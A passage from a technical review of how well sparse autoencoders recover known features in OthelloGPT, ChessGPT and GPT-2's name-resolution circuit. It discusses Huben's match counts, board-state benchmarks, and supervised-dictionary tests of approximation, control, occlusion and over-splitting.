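This gives 192 detectors. All had an AUROC above 0.9 except the 12 for the central squares, which are never empty and flip often. The other 180 were the targets, and a latent counted as a match if it had an AUROC above 0.9 for one of them. Huben calls the 0.9 threshold semi-arbitrary.

These targets differ from the features in the synthetic tests in two ways that the report doesn't discuss. First, the three detectors for a square always sum to zero, so any two determine the third. Second, the targets are far less sparse, because every square is in exactly one state and each board position therefore contains 60 of the 180 targets, or one in three. In the data on which Sharkey and colleagues got nearly perfect recovery, about one in a hundred features was present at a time.

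The SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the activations, and was trained with an L1 penalty. Its encoder and decoder shared weights, and it had no decoder bias. Huben trained it for four epochs on 100,000 games, or about 21 million activations in total. It left 17% of the variance unexplained, with an L0 of about 122 and almost no dead latents.

### Nine matches, all for empty squares

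Nine of the 180 targets had a matching latent, and all nine were for empty squares. The best latent for a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner square. The best for any other square had an AUROC of 0.83.

Huben's explanation is that these are the easy cases. A square is empty if nobody has played there, so the model only has to check whether that move appears earlier in the game. A disc in a corner can't be flipped, so its owner is whoever placed it. For all other discs, the model has to keep track of flips. This explanation fits an earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues that a probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the model's first attention step, before most of the computation.

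Huben then trained the SAE ten times with different starting weights and data orders. Matches kept appearing in the same places, mostly the corners and the ring of 12 squares around the centre, so the nine matches weren't due to luck in one training run. The corners were the only squares where any latent passed 0.9 for own or enemy discs. Players can reach the squares around the centre from the start of the game, which may make them more prominent in the data, but Huben didn't test this.

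He also looked for latents that detect legal moves and often seemed to find them, but some turned out to detect empty squares instead. Every legal move is on an empty square, and many empty squares are legal moves, so a latent that detects empty squares also scores well as a detector of legal moves.

One of the latents that failed the test fired strongly when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly when E2 to E6 did. A person can easily understand this latent, but it doesn't match any of the 180 targets.

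### What an AUROC above 0.9 requires

The threshold is hard on latents like that one, even when they are never wrong. Suppose a latent fires only when a certain target is present, but on just a share $R$ of those occasions. A random position with the target then scores higher than one without it with probability $R$, and otherwise they tie (which counts half), so

$$\text{AUROC}=R+\tfrac12(1-R)=\tfrac12(1+R).$$

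To pass 0.9, the latent has to fire on more than 80% of the positions where the target is present.

A latent might fire when C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine, the pattern that makes C1 a legal move along that diagonal. D2 is yours whenever this latent fires, but if D2 is yours in 30% of positions and the whole pattern occurs in 3%, then $R$ is 0.1 and the AUROC for "D2 is yours" is only 0.55, barely better than chance. An SAE could contain a dozen such latents that together reveal the state of D2 nearly every time, and still have no latent that counts as a match for it.

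Huben's count is therefore a good test of whether the SAE has one latent for each state of each square. It doesn't show whether information about the board is missing from the dictionary, since that information may be spread over several latents. Some of it may also be in the 17% of variance that the SAE failed to explain. One check would have been to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see whether the model still predicted legal moves, but Huben hadn't done this.

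### Problems with the experiment

Readers of the report raised several technical problems. The most obvious was that Huben had trained the game model on only 640,000 games, so it made illegal predictions 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original. His probes had an error rate of 10%, compared with 0.5% in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023). A model that tracks the board less accurately might well have fewer board features for an SAE to find.

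The best evidence that the weak game model wasn't to blame comes from a team in Nanda's group at MATS, a research training programme. The team had already trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original model, with various widths and penalties, and said in a comment that their results were extremely similar. They had not written up the work, so there are no numbers to compare.

The SAE may have been undertrained. One reader pointed out that plotting the logarithm of L0 against the logarithm of the unexplained variance gave a nearly straight line in his experiments, but not in Huben's. Longer training had also improved the SAE a lot. The reader thought 10 or 100 times as much data would be reasonable.

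Joseph Bloom, another SAE researcher, suspected that an L0 of 122 was too high for the latents to be interpretable. Huben had accepted that value because a perfect match to his targets would need 64 active latents, one for each square, and he wanted to leave room for whatever else the model represents. Bloom was also concerned about the shared encoder and decoder weights and the missing decoder bias.

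The choice of layer made the biggest difference. When Huben trained SAEs on earlier layers, he found up to 30 matches at layer 3. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder raised the count slightly, and he revised the headline result to 33 of 180. That is nearly four times the original 9 but only 18% of the targets. Nearly all the new matches were for squares around the centre or at the edge of the board. The 20 squares in the ring between them had almost none, whether or not the encoder and decoder shared weights.

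### "You don't get to pick the ontology"

Bloom's main objection would apply even if the experiment were flawless. He thought Huben had no good reason to expect the 180 targets, except perhaps latents for whether a square is a legal move. As he put it, "you don't get to pick the ontology".

SAEs recover the true features of simple synthetic data, where we may really know the true ontology. Bloom thinks it's a stretch to reason the same way about OthelloGPT merely because a probe can read information that people find important.

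A network can contain readable information without having a unit for it. To predict what an SAE should find, we need some idea of the algorithm the network runs. OthelloGPT must represent enough to predict legal moves, but many different sets of concepts would allow that. Nobody had a good description of its algorithm at the time, so Bloom thought people should have been less sure what an SAE ought to find.

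Finally, even if the network has a unit for some feature A, the L1 penalty favours latents for combinations such as "A and B" and "A and not B", as the toy experiments with colours and shapes showed. Bloom therefore predicted that a few latents together should classify the board well even where no single latent does, and he suggested testing this with sparse probes on the latents.

Another researcher, Logan Riggs, suggested a similar explanation to a reader. If long runs of discs of the same colour are common in the data, a latent for the whole run may give a lower loss than separate latents for its squares. Huben's latent for F2 to F6 looks like an example. If this explanation is right, different game data might help much more than changes to the SAE's training.

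Huben agreed that researchers don't get to pick the ontology, and said this was partly what interested him. OthelloGPT might contain both a human-understandable ontology and an alien one, in which case an SAE could find many interpretable latents and still miss the ontology that people understand best. He asked what would happen if the same were true of a very capable AI system that we needed to understand for safety. He wanted to give a single counterexample to the inference that if a model contains a human-understandable ontology and an SAE finds interpretable latents, the SAE has found that ontology. He accepted Bloom's complaint that his claims sounded more general than one experiment could support, and toned them down.

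Bloom's objection and Huben's reply are more compatible than they sound, because Bloom is addressing whether the SAE made a mistake and Huben is addressing whether someone can rely on it. For example, a safety team might search the dictionary for a latent that tracks a particular dangerous fact, to learn whether the model represents it. If the SAE has divided that fact among fifty more specific latents, the team may well miss it, even if the SAE is faithful to the model. The team could have trained a probe instead, as long as they knew what to look for and had labelled examples.

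Bloom's second step is weaker for OthelloGPT than it would be for most models, because Nanda and colleagues had shown that edits along the mine and yours directions change the predicted moves in the right way. That makes it hard to dismiss the board as information the model holds but doesn't use. But it doesn't prove that the model represents each square as a separate feature. If the model stored combinations like "D2 is yours and E3 is mine", the probe direction for D2 would overlap with many of them, and adding it could shift them all at once. To settle this, we need to know which features the model computes with, and these seem to change from layer to layer.

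### Early and middle layers build the board

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarise the picture that several studies support. The first five layers work out the board, and the next two use it to find legal moves. (They exclude the last layer from this division, since it seems to do some final cleaning up.)

OthelloGPT starts computing the board by recording which player moved where. Hazineh and colleagues found that nearly all the attention heads in the first four layers attend only to one player's moves, either those of the player about to move or those of the opponent. This fits labelling pieces as "mine" and "yours" much better than labelling them as black and white. Later neurons correct the record for flips. Singh and colleagues cite one from earlier work that responds when the latest move was at A4 and both B4 and C4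 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule of thumb changes three squares at once, so even though the model is computing a board made of single squares, some of the neurons involved update several squares together.

Nanda and colleagues found that the model also has a direction for whether the latest move flipped a given disc. The model uses this direction, since subtracting it reduced the errors on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. But the 180 targets don't include it, so anyone scoring an SAE against them would count a latent for "just flipped" as a miss.

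In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer with ten random starts. In layer 1, the latents that best classified squares were mostly for corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, they also covered the central squares. This roughly matches where Huben found his matches, but the numbers aren't comparable with his, because Du and colleagues kept the best 50 latents from each run and counted anything with an AUROC above 0.7.

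Du and colleagues also report latents for stability, meaning that a disc can't be flipped for the rest of the game. These appeared mostly in layers 2 to 4. I don't think the evidence shows that the model represents stability, which would be surprising because stability matters for strategy and the model was trained on random moves, not to win. One latent in layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.95 for a corner, and its scores fell steadily from 0.91 to 0.85 for the next five squares along the edge. A latent that only detects a disc in that corner would produce much the same pattern, because the study counts an edge disc as stable when it is next to a stable one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability latents may be made up of simpler features such as corners and edges. The latents also varied between random starts.

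### Late layers look for legal moves

Hazineh and colleagues tested the use of the board at each layer separately. They changed the board at one layer and checked whether the predictions changed to match. This worked mostly in the middle layers. In the last two it had no effect at all, although a linear probe could still read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Their explanation is that the model has already used the board by then. (A model with only one layer gave an even clearer warning about probes: they could read its board fairly well, but edits didn't affect its moves.)

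An SAE has to reconstruct leftover information too, so this alone can't explain why Huben's SAE missed the board at layer 6. But the signal may be weaker there relative to everything else, as one reader of his report suggested after seeing the same trend while training SAEs on the original model. In that reader's SAEs, latents for single squares were rare in the late layers and more common in the middle ones, where they also appeared outside the central ring. Late-layer latents more often represented several neighbouring squares together.

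Singh and colleagues found the same kind of unit among the model's own neurons. They fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Typical rules combine an empty square, an opponent's disc next to it and the player's own disc behind that, like the diagonal pattern at C1 above.

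They then switched off the neurons for one such pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. For squares outside the central 4×4, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.8% of cases. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But the low 7.7% rate means the model usually has other ways to find the move. More than half of the neurons in that layer also don't fit a small tree.

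So at layer 6, many of the units the model computes with are combinations of squares. An SAE that learned them would represent the model correctly but fail Huben's test, as Bloom suspected. His objection is weaker at layer 3, where the model is still building the board and edits to single squares take effect. Huben's SAE found only about 30 of the targets there. That shortfall may be due partly to the SAE being small and undertrained, and partly to the L1 penalty.

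The board isn't always necessary for predicting legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

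A thesis from UCLA, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measures how well human concepts fit the latents at each depth. It uses a smaller 6×6 game and fits decision trees to the latents, using a hand-written list of board features. The trees matched 35.8% of SAE latents almost perfectly (an F1 above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 6.8% by layer 5. More powerful classifiers didn't help much. The thesis attributes most of the failures to concepts missing from the hand-written list, a point Bloom also made.

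The two studies used very different cutoffs, which may explain why this trend seems to conflict with the rule-based neurons that Singh and colleagues found in the late layers. A unit can follow a rule fairly well without matching it 99% of the time.

### More latents and better training

The later SAEs also give some idea of what Huben would have found with more resources. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight SAE designs on the sixth layer of a well-trained OthelloGPT. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, eight times as many as Huben's, and an L0 between 184 and 260. They trained three of the SAEs on 300 million activations each and took the other five, along with the scoring methods, from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024).

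One of the scores, coverage, is similar to Huben's count. It takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each state of each square, and averages the results. Across all the SAEs that Cao and colleagues tried, coverage reached about 0.5. The maximum possible is 0.667, because the score ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 states. The average for own and enemy discs was therefore about 0.75, compared with roughly 0.4 for a latent that fired on every position. That is better than an SAE whose only matches were empty squares, which coverage ignores, but still far from one clean latent for each state.

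Cao and colleagues also rebuilt the whole board from many latents, using only those that almost never fire wrongly for at least one square. The F1 of the rebuilt boards ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 across the eight designs. The best result roughly matches Bloom's prediction of a dictionary that contains most of the board without a separate latent for every square. The worst design had a similar L0 to the best, so an SAE can lose much of the board, or at least fail to store it in latents this precise.

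## Scoring dictionaries against chess and Othello boards

Huben's test looked for one latent per state of a square and found 33 matches out of 180. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, uses board positions as a benchmark for comparing SAEs. One of its scores is also based on a single latent per state, but another allows several latents to identify a state together.

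### About 1,000 questions about a position

The benchmark uses two models with the same architecture, OthelloGPT and ChessGPT. ChessGPT was trained on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. It reads each game as text, one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), without being shown the board, and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

The ground truth is a list of board state properties, which are yes-or-no questions about a position that a program can answer:

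- 768 ask whether a given chess piece is on a given square (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares).
- 128 ask whether a given Othello square holds a disc of one side or the other.
- 140 concern chess tactics and rules. Of these, 128 ask which squares the opponent threatens and which squares the player can move to. The other 12 cover things like check, castling rights and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king.

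Like OthelloGPT, ChessGPT seems to represent the board from the perspective of the player to move. One latent fires for a knight on e7 when white is to move and for a knight on e2 when black is; these are the same square from opposite sides of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before white's moves, where "white" and "mine" mean the same thing.

They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

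### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both scores first turn each latent into an on/off detector. A latent counts as on when its value is above some fraction of its maximum, and the benchmark tries ten fractions from 0% to 90%.

Coverage is the average best F1 from the previous section, now taken over any list $G$ of properties:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_j F_1(j,g),$$

where $F_1(j,g)$ is the F1 of latent $j$ as a detector of property $g$. A dictionary scores 1 if it has a perfect detector for every property.

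Board reconstruction uses the latents together:

1. On 1,000 games, find every property that is present at least 95% of the time when a given latent is on. The latent gets all of those properties as labels, or none.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict a property whenever any latent with that label is on.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one using F1, ignoring empty squares.

Suppose three latents fire only when a white knight is on f3, each on a different third of those positions. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5, and so is the coverage for this property. Reconstruction combines the three and gets an F1 of 1. All three would fail Huben's test, since each has an AUROC of only 0.67.

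So a latent no longer has to catch every case of a property, and it can stand for a pattern of several squares. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the paper, Karvonen says studies of chess players partly motivated this choice. Experts remember realistic positions very well but not random ones, which suggests that they store patterns rather than single squares, and a model might too. He calls the 95% cutoff arbitrary.

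### Latent 172

Karvonen's example is ChessGPT latent 172. When it is active at all, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. If we count only activations above 20% of the maximum, the knight is always there. Above 50%, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%. The latent is a precise detector of the knight at any threshold, but of the bishop only at a high one. Its activation also gives vague information about black's pawns, which are spread over many squares, but no single square has a 95% chance of holding one.

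A black bishop on g4 attacks a knight on f3, so the two often appear together in real games. A reader of the post asked whether the latent might represent a particular opening, with the pawns varying by how far the opening has progressed. If so, the latent would be a sensible unit for a chess model, even though the list of properties doesn't include openings.

The choice of threshold also discards some information. The best scores usually come from thresholds of 0%, 10% or 20%, because higher ones miss too many cases. At these low thresholds, the benchmark may use latent 172 for the knight and ignore the information it carries about the bishop.

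### The scores

These are the best results for piece and disc positions:

| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

SAEs do not score well on the control, a model with random weights, so the high reconstruction scores on the game models depend on something those models learned in training. If SAEs had also scored well on the control, the scores would reflect the input text or the SAEs' own flexibility.

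Cao and colleagues point out that the maximum coverage for Othello is 0.667. Given that maximum, a coverage of 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.78 for the discs. The random model's 0.27 corresponds to about 0.41, roughly what a latent that is always on would get. The linear probe's 0.99 is above the maximum, so it must be on a different scale.

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. The probes still do better than the SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs miss some of what the model represents. But part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which discards a latent that is right 90% of the time and can't combine several weak signals as a probe can.

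After submitting the paper, Karvonen also applied both scores directly to the sixth layer's MLP neurons, without an SAE. He reports that OthelloGPT's neurons did surprisingly well on both coverage and reconstruction, although SAEs did better on reconstruction. This fits the rule-based neurons that Singh and colleagues found in OthelloGPT, and it means that a high score can't be attributed entirely to the SAE.

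### Pieces that haven't moved

The chess text includes move numbers, and early in a game most pieces are still where they started. A latent that fires only around move 3 would be a precise detector of many pieces without encoding anything about the particular game. The benchmark therefore doesn't score pieces on their starting squares.

After ChessGPT's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, an SAE's reconstruction score rises from 0.01 to 0.52 when the score includes pieces on their starting squares. A linear probe at the sixth layer gains only 0.01 from the same change.

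### En passant and pins

The 140 other chess properties vary much more. The table below gives F1 scores for some of them. The last column is the coverage of an SAE trained on the random model.

| Property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | Coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
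| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Fork available | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The most impressive result is for en passant. This capture is rare because it is legal only right after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside the player's own pawn. An SAE trained without labels still has a latent that detects it with an F1 of 0.90, while the random model's activations contain almost no usable signal for it.

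The latent with the perfect score for check may only be responding to a recent plus sign, since chess notation puts a "+" after a move that gives check. The random-weight control doesn't rule this out, because training could make the symbol easier to read from the model's activations even if the model never computes whether a king is in check.

For the queen, the random model does nearly as well as the trained one, so the high score is almost no evidence that the SAE has found anything about the board. The 0.54 for being able to give check is similarly weak evidence, because a latent that is always on has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a property present in a share $p$ of positions, which is 0.52 if $p$ is 35%.

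The results for pins are harder to interpret because the probe also does badly on them. Shi and colleagues argue that researchers using the benchmark should check that the model represents a property at all before blaming an SAE for low coverage. Probes fall below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 concepts the paper compares, and SAEs also tend to do worst on those. Karvonen and colleagues show one latent that involves pins, but only those created when a player blocks a check along a diagonal. This latent could be a good unit for the model and still score badly for "piece is pinned", because it misses all other pins.

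(The paper's comparison by concept also gives lower scores for chess piece positions, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, instead of 0.48 and 0.85. It doesn't explain the difference, so the scores for individual concepts may understate the best SAEs.)

### Why expect the model to track the board?

Karvonen gives three reasons to think the models track the board. Linear probes recover more than 99% of the board. Researchers can use the probes' directions to edit the model's internal board, and its moves change accordingly. And there are far too many possible games to memorise, about $10^{58}$ in Othello and even more in chess, so tracking the board may be the only way to predict legal moves so reliably.

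The second reason is the strongest, because a probe can read information that the model never uses. The third is weaker, because late in an Othello game the model often computes the legal moves before it finishes computing the board state. Karvonen calls the assumption reasonable but says he has no strong guarantee of it. He is less sure that ChessGPT represents higher-level concepts, such as forks, at all.

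Singh and colleagues trained a probe that read the board from OthelloGPT's activations with 99.4% accuracy, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, which is chance level for three equally likely states. So the model doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board that an SAE could have found instead.

Even so, the 192 states of the squares may not be separate units. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the colour as two concepts that combine into a state such as "C4 is mine". Cao and colleagues tested a probe that builds all 192 states from shared parts for squares and colours. It was 99.2% accurate with 58% as many parameters as an ordinary linear probe, which was 99.4% accurate. A standard SAE can't combine parts in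 this way, because each latent adds the same direction wherever it fires.

Nobody knows what coverage a perfect SAE should have. Karvonen says a dictionary faithful to the model might score well below 1, because the model's own units may be combinations of squares.

### What the scores can rank

The benchmark can still compare SAEs on the same model. Researchers usually compare SAEs by L0, the average number of active latents, and by loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by those measures, but the larger ones had higher board scores. Board scores were also highest for SAEs that achieved good loss recovered with few active latents, which researchers already thought were the best.

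Karvonen and colleagues used the benchmark to test a training method of their own, called p-annealing. It replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_j z_j^{\,p},$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p=1$ this is the L1 penalty. At 0.2, a latent with a value of 4 costs only 1.3 times as much as one with a value of 1, so the penalty depends mostly on how many latents are active and causes less shrinkage. Starting at 1 makes training less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. SAEs trained this way had better coverage than standard ones and were about as good as Gated SAEs, a design that needs 50% more computation per pass because it decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

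A dictionary with a higher score isn't necessarily closer to the model's own features. In the toy data with two colours and two shapes, the composed latent for "green circle" is a perfectly precise detector of green and of circles, so the four composed latents together reconstruct every input and score 1, the same as the true dictionary. Coverage does differ, at 0.67 for the composed latents and 1 for the true ones, but only because we have already decided that colours and shapes are the right features. If the model used colour-shape pairs instead, the wrong dictionary would have the higher coverage.

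Wider SAEs also have an advantage in both scores because more latents give more chances of a good match, which may explain some of the preference for 8,192 latents. p-annealing doesn't remove the incentive to merge features either. When every input is a pair, the same calculation as for the L1 penalty shows that the composed dictionary has a 46% lower penalty at $p=0.2$, compared with 29% lower at $p=1$.

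### Later uses of the benchmark

Later studies have used these scores on new designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no clear difference on ChessGPT between Matryoshka SAEs and four other designs at an L0 of up to 150. Above that, Matryoshka did somewhat worse, perhaps because 150 active latents is a lot for activations with only 512 dimensions. The paper bases its main conclusions on the language model Gemma-2-2b. Matryoshka's strength may be in learning general concepts alongside specific ones, which would make the chess result less surprising, since a list of pieces on squares has no such hierarchy. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) applies the 768 chess properties and the coverage score to models designed to be interpretable without a separate SAE.

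Zhang (2026), in the UCLA thesis on 6×6 Othello, fits board features to each latent rather than searching for a latent that matches each feature. A latent that represents a pattern of squares can therefore score well, whereas coverage would penalise it. In the first layer, the method almost perfectly described 58.1% of the latents in a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its own input. The results still depend on the hand-written list of features, but the list no longer has to contain the exact units the model uses.

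Cao and colleagues used the benchmark to help choose SAEs for detecting illegal moves in Othello games without labels. Their detector measures how far the activation moves between turns and treats unusually short steps as suspicious. It had an AUROC of 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of a Gated SAE, the best of eight designs. Comparing the designs' board scores with their results on tasks like this would help show whether a better match to the board makes an SAE more useful.

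## Language-model tasks where researchers supply the concepts

Unlike a board position, a sentence has no obvious list of features. Researchers who want a ground truth for a language model therefore pick a narrow task, decide which facts about the input matter for it, and score SAEs against those facts. This gives them a label for every input, but the model may divide up the input differently, as a network trained on a board game may, so they need some other reason to think it uses the same concepts.

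### Mary, John and the order of their names

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, gets such sentences right about 91% of the time. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses this task because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which of the model's attention heads solve it. Attention heads move information between word positions. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal about who it is and where it first appeared, and the last group uses that signal to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one to the output.

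Makelov and his co-authors describe each sentence by three attributes taken from this account: the name that is the answer (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. They then compute a supervised dictionary, which has one feature for each value of each attribute. The feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where the answer is Mary, minus the average over all sentences:

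$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb E[a\mid \text{answer}=\text{Mary}]-\mathbb E[a].$$

The attributes vary independently in these data, so the effects of the repeated name and the order cancel out in the average. The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three features:

$$\hat a=\mathbb E[a]+u_{\text{answer}}+u_{\text{repeated}}+u_{\text{order}}.$$

With 216 names, the dictionary has 434 features, and exactly three are present in each sentence. Unlike an SAE's latents, which vary in strength, these features are either on or off. If a linear probe can't recover an attribute from the activations at all, the vectors for that attribute's features shrink to zero as the dataset grows, so adding an irrelevant attribute does little harm.

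The supervised dictionary serves as a standard of comparison for SAEs, in three kinds of test:

- **Approximation.** Replace the activations with their reconstructions and see how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. Then do the opposite, keeping only the average and the reconstruction error, and see how much of it disappears.
- **Control.** Change "Mary" to another name inside the activation by subtracting one feature and adding another. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does with the real activation from a sentence containing the new name.
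- **Interpretability.** Look for a simple description of when each latent fires, such as "the repeated name is John", and score it by F1. The supervised features score 1 by definition, so for them the authors check something harder, whether attention scores break down into a few interactions between features. Most interactions are close to zero, and the others mostly match the known circuit.

An SAE might not have a single latent for "the answer is Mary", so the control test searches the latents active in the two sentences for a small set whose removal and addition brings one activation closest to the other. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 93,000 in total, could make any edit by swapping one latent, but the swap would replace the whole sentence rather than change one attribute. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction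 each edit removes.

### SAEs trained on the task and on web text

Makelov and his co-authors trained some SAEs only on sentences from this task and others on ordinary web text. The task-trained L1 SAEs passed the approximation tests. At almost every location in the circuit, they recovered the model's preference for the right name to within 20%, with fewer than 25 active latents. But they were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. Gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary on control, even when an edit could change only two latents. These TopK SAEs had three active latents per activation, as many as the supervised dictionary has features.

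SAEs did significantly worse when their decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values. In a second task, GPT-2 Small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping as few as two latents gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit.

SAEs trained on web text did worse on approximation and much worse on control. Changing 32 latents sometimes had no noticeable effect, even though many latents in these SAEs had clear descriptions, with an F1 above 0.8. A latent can evidently be easy to describe but not very useful for editing.

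The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the web-text SAEs for this task were all of the L1 type, which had also performed poorly at control when trained on the task. Many were also poor SAEs by ordinary standards, recovering between 40% and 90% of the model's performance on web text. But a smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Makelov and his co-authors trained TopK SAEs on the general training data of a small story-writing model, then tested them on sentences about a child who loves both an animal and a sport. Supervised edits changed the animal about as well as real activations did (73% against 77%), while edits of up to eight latents were less effective.

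A task-trained SAE is trained on data in which almost nothing varies except the names, the order and a few details of the template, so it has little else to represent. Its good scores are therefore weaker evidence about the general-purpose SAEs that researchers usually use.

### Occlusion: the stronger feature hides the weaker one

One attention head in the circuit, the first in layer 10, represents both names in the vector it uses to compute where to attend. Removing either name from this vector changes the model's preference for the right name. Yet SAEs trained on the vector learned latents for most of the answers but very few of the repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

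The researchers tried dictionaries of 1,024 to 8,192 latents and a wide range of penalties. At the best penalty, the largest dictionary had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the answers but only 10% of the repeated names. A shortage of latents can't explain the gap, because 432 would cover both lists.

The supervised features for the answer are slightly longer on average than those for the repeated name, which suggested that length was the cause. There is reason to expect this, because leaving out a feature of length 3 adds 9 to the squared-error loss, while leaving out one of length 2 adds only 4. To test this, the researchers subtracted part of the answer's feature from every activation and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more latents the SAEs learned for repeated names and the fewer for answers.

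They also built a toy version in which each synthetic activation is the sum of one random direction from a strong list and one from a weak list, with average lengths matched to the real ones. When a match required an F1 of at least 0.9, SAEs readily found a latent for each strong feature but had more trouble with the weak ones. This difference disappeared at lower thresholds, whereas in GPT-2 the gap was already very large at 0.5. So strength matters, but the toy data don't reproduce the whole effect, and something else about the repeated names probably makes them harder to find.

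### Over-splitting: ten latents for a yes-or-no fact

The order of the names has only two values, so two latents should be enough, but SAEs often used ten or more for it in the same attention head. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same order. The sets hardly overlapped, and nobody could find a meaning for them. Separate training runs produced similar latents more often than expected by chance, so this over-splitting wasn't just due to random starts or overfitting.

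The toy demonstration uses two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 2 from it. For a human reader, the ideal SAE has one latent for each cloud. SAEs with two latents learned roughly this at suitable penalties. But an SAE with 1,000 latents, pointing in directions drawn at random from the same clouds, had a lower loss at every penalty tested. The losses are estimates for unlimited data, so more training examples wouldn't give the two-latent solution the lower loss.

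The sizes involved help explain the over-splitting. The spread of the points contributes 100 to their average squared length, while the distance between the centres contributes only 4. Two latents along the line between the centres can reconstruct only the variation along that line, which leaves about 95% of the squared length as error. Extra latents reduce the error by fitting individual points, so training favours subdividing a cloud even when it contains no further categories. Makelov and his co-authors avoid calling over-splitting a failure, since a yes-or-no attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations.

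### Would other attributes have passed?

The evidence for the three attributes comes from the earlier circuit analysis and the edits. Both are better evidence than a probe's accuracy. The edits are especially useful because they have to reproduce what the model does with a real activation from the changed sentence, not just change its answer.

Some reasonable alternatives fail. One describes each sentence by its first, second and third names, which are Mary, John and John in the example. These names determine all three original attributes, but the description gave a poor approximation of the model. One reason, which the paper doesn't give, is that a sum of fixed vectors, one for each name in each position, can't represent whether the answer comes first or second. The answer comes first in "Mary, John, John" and "John, Mary, Mary", and second in "John, Mary, John" and "Mary, John, Mary". Both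 pairs contain each name once in each position, so the vectors for each pair add up to the same total. To represent the order, the totals would have to differ. Similarly, relabelling the discs in Othello kept the same information, but only one set of labels made it linear.

The researchers also tried an alternative description that passes the tests. It has two attributes: the answer combined with its position, and the repeated name combined with its position. This allows "Mary, mentioned first" and "Mary, mentioned second" to have unrelated features. In practice, the learned features were close to a name feature plus half of an order feature, and the original dictionary explained between 91% and 100% of the variance in the new reconstructions, depending on the part of the circuit. The two descriptions therefore perform about equally well. The original is simpler, but the tests don't show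 that the model has separate units for name and order rather than units for the combinations.

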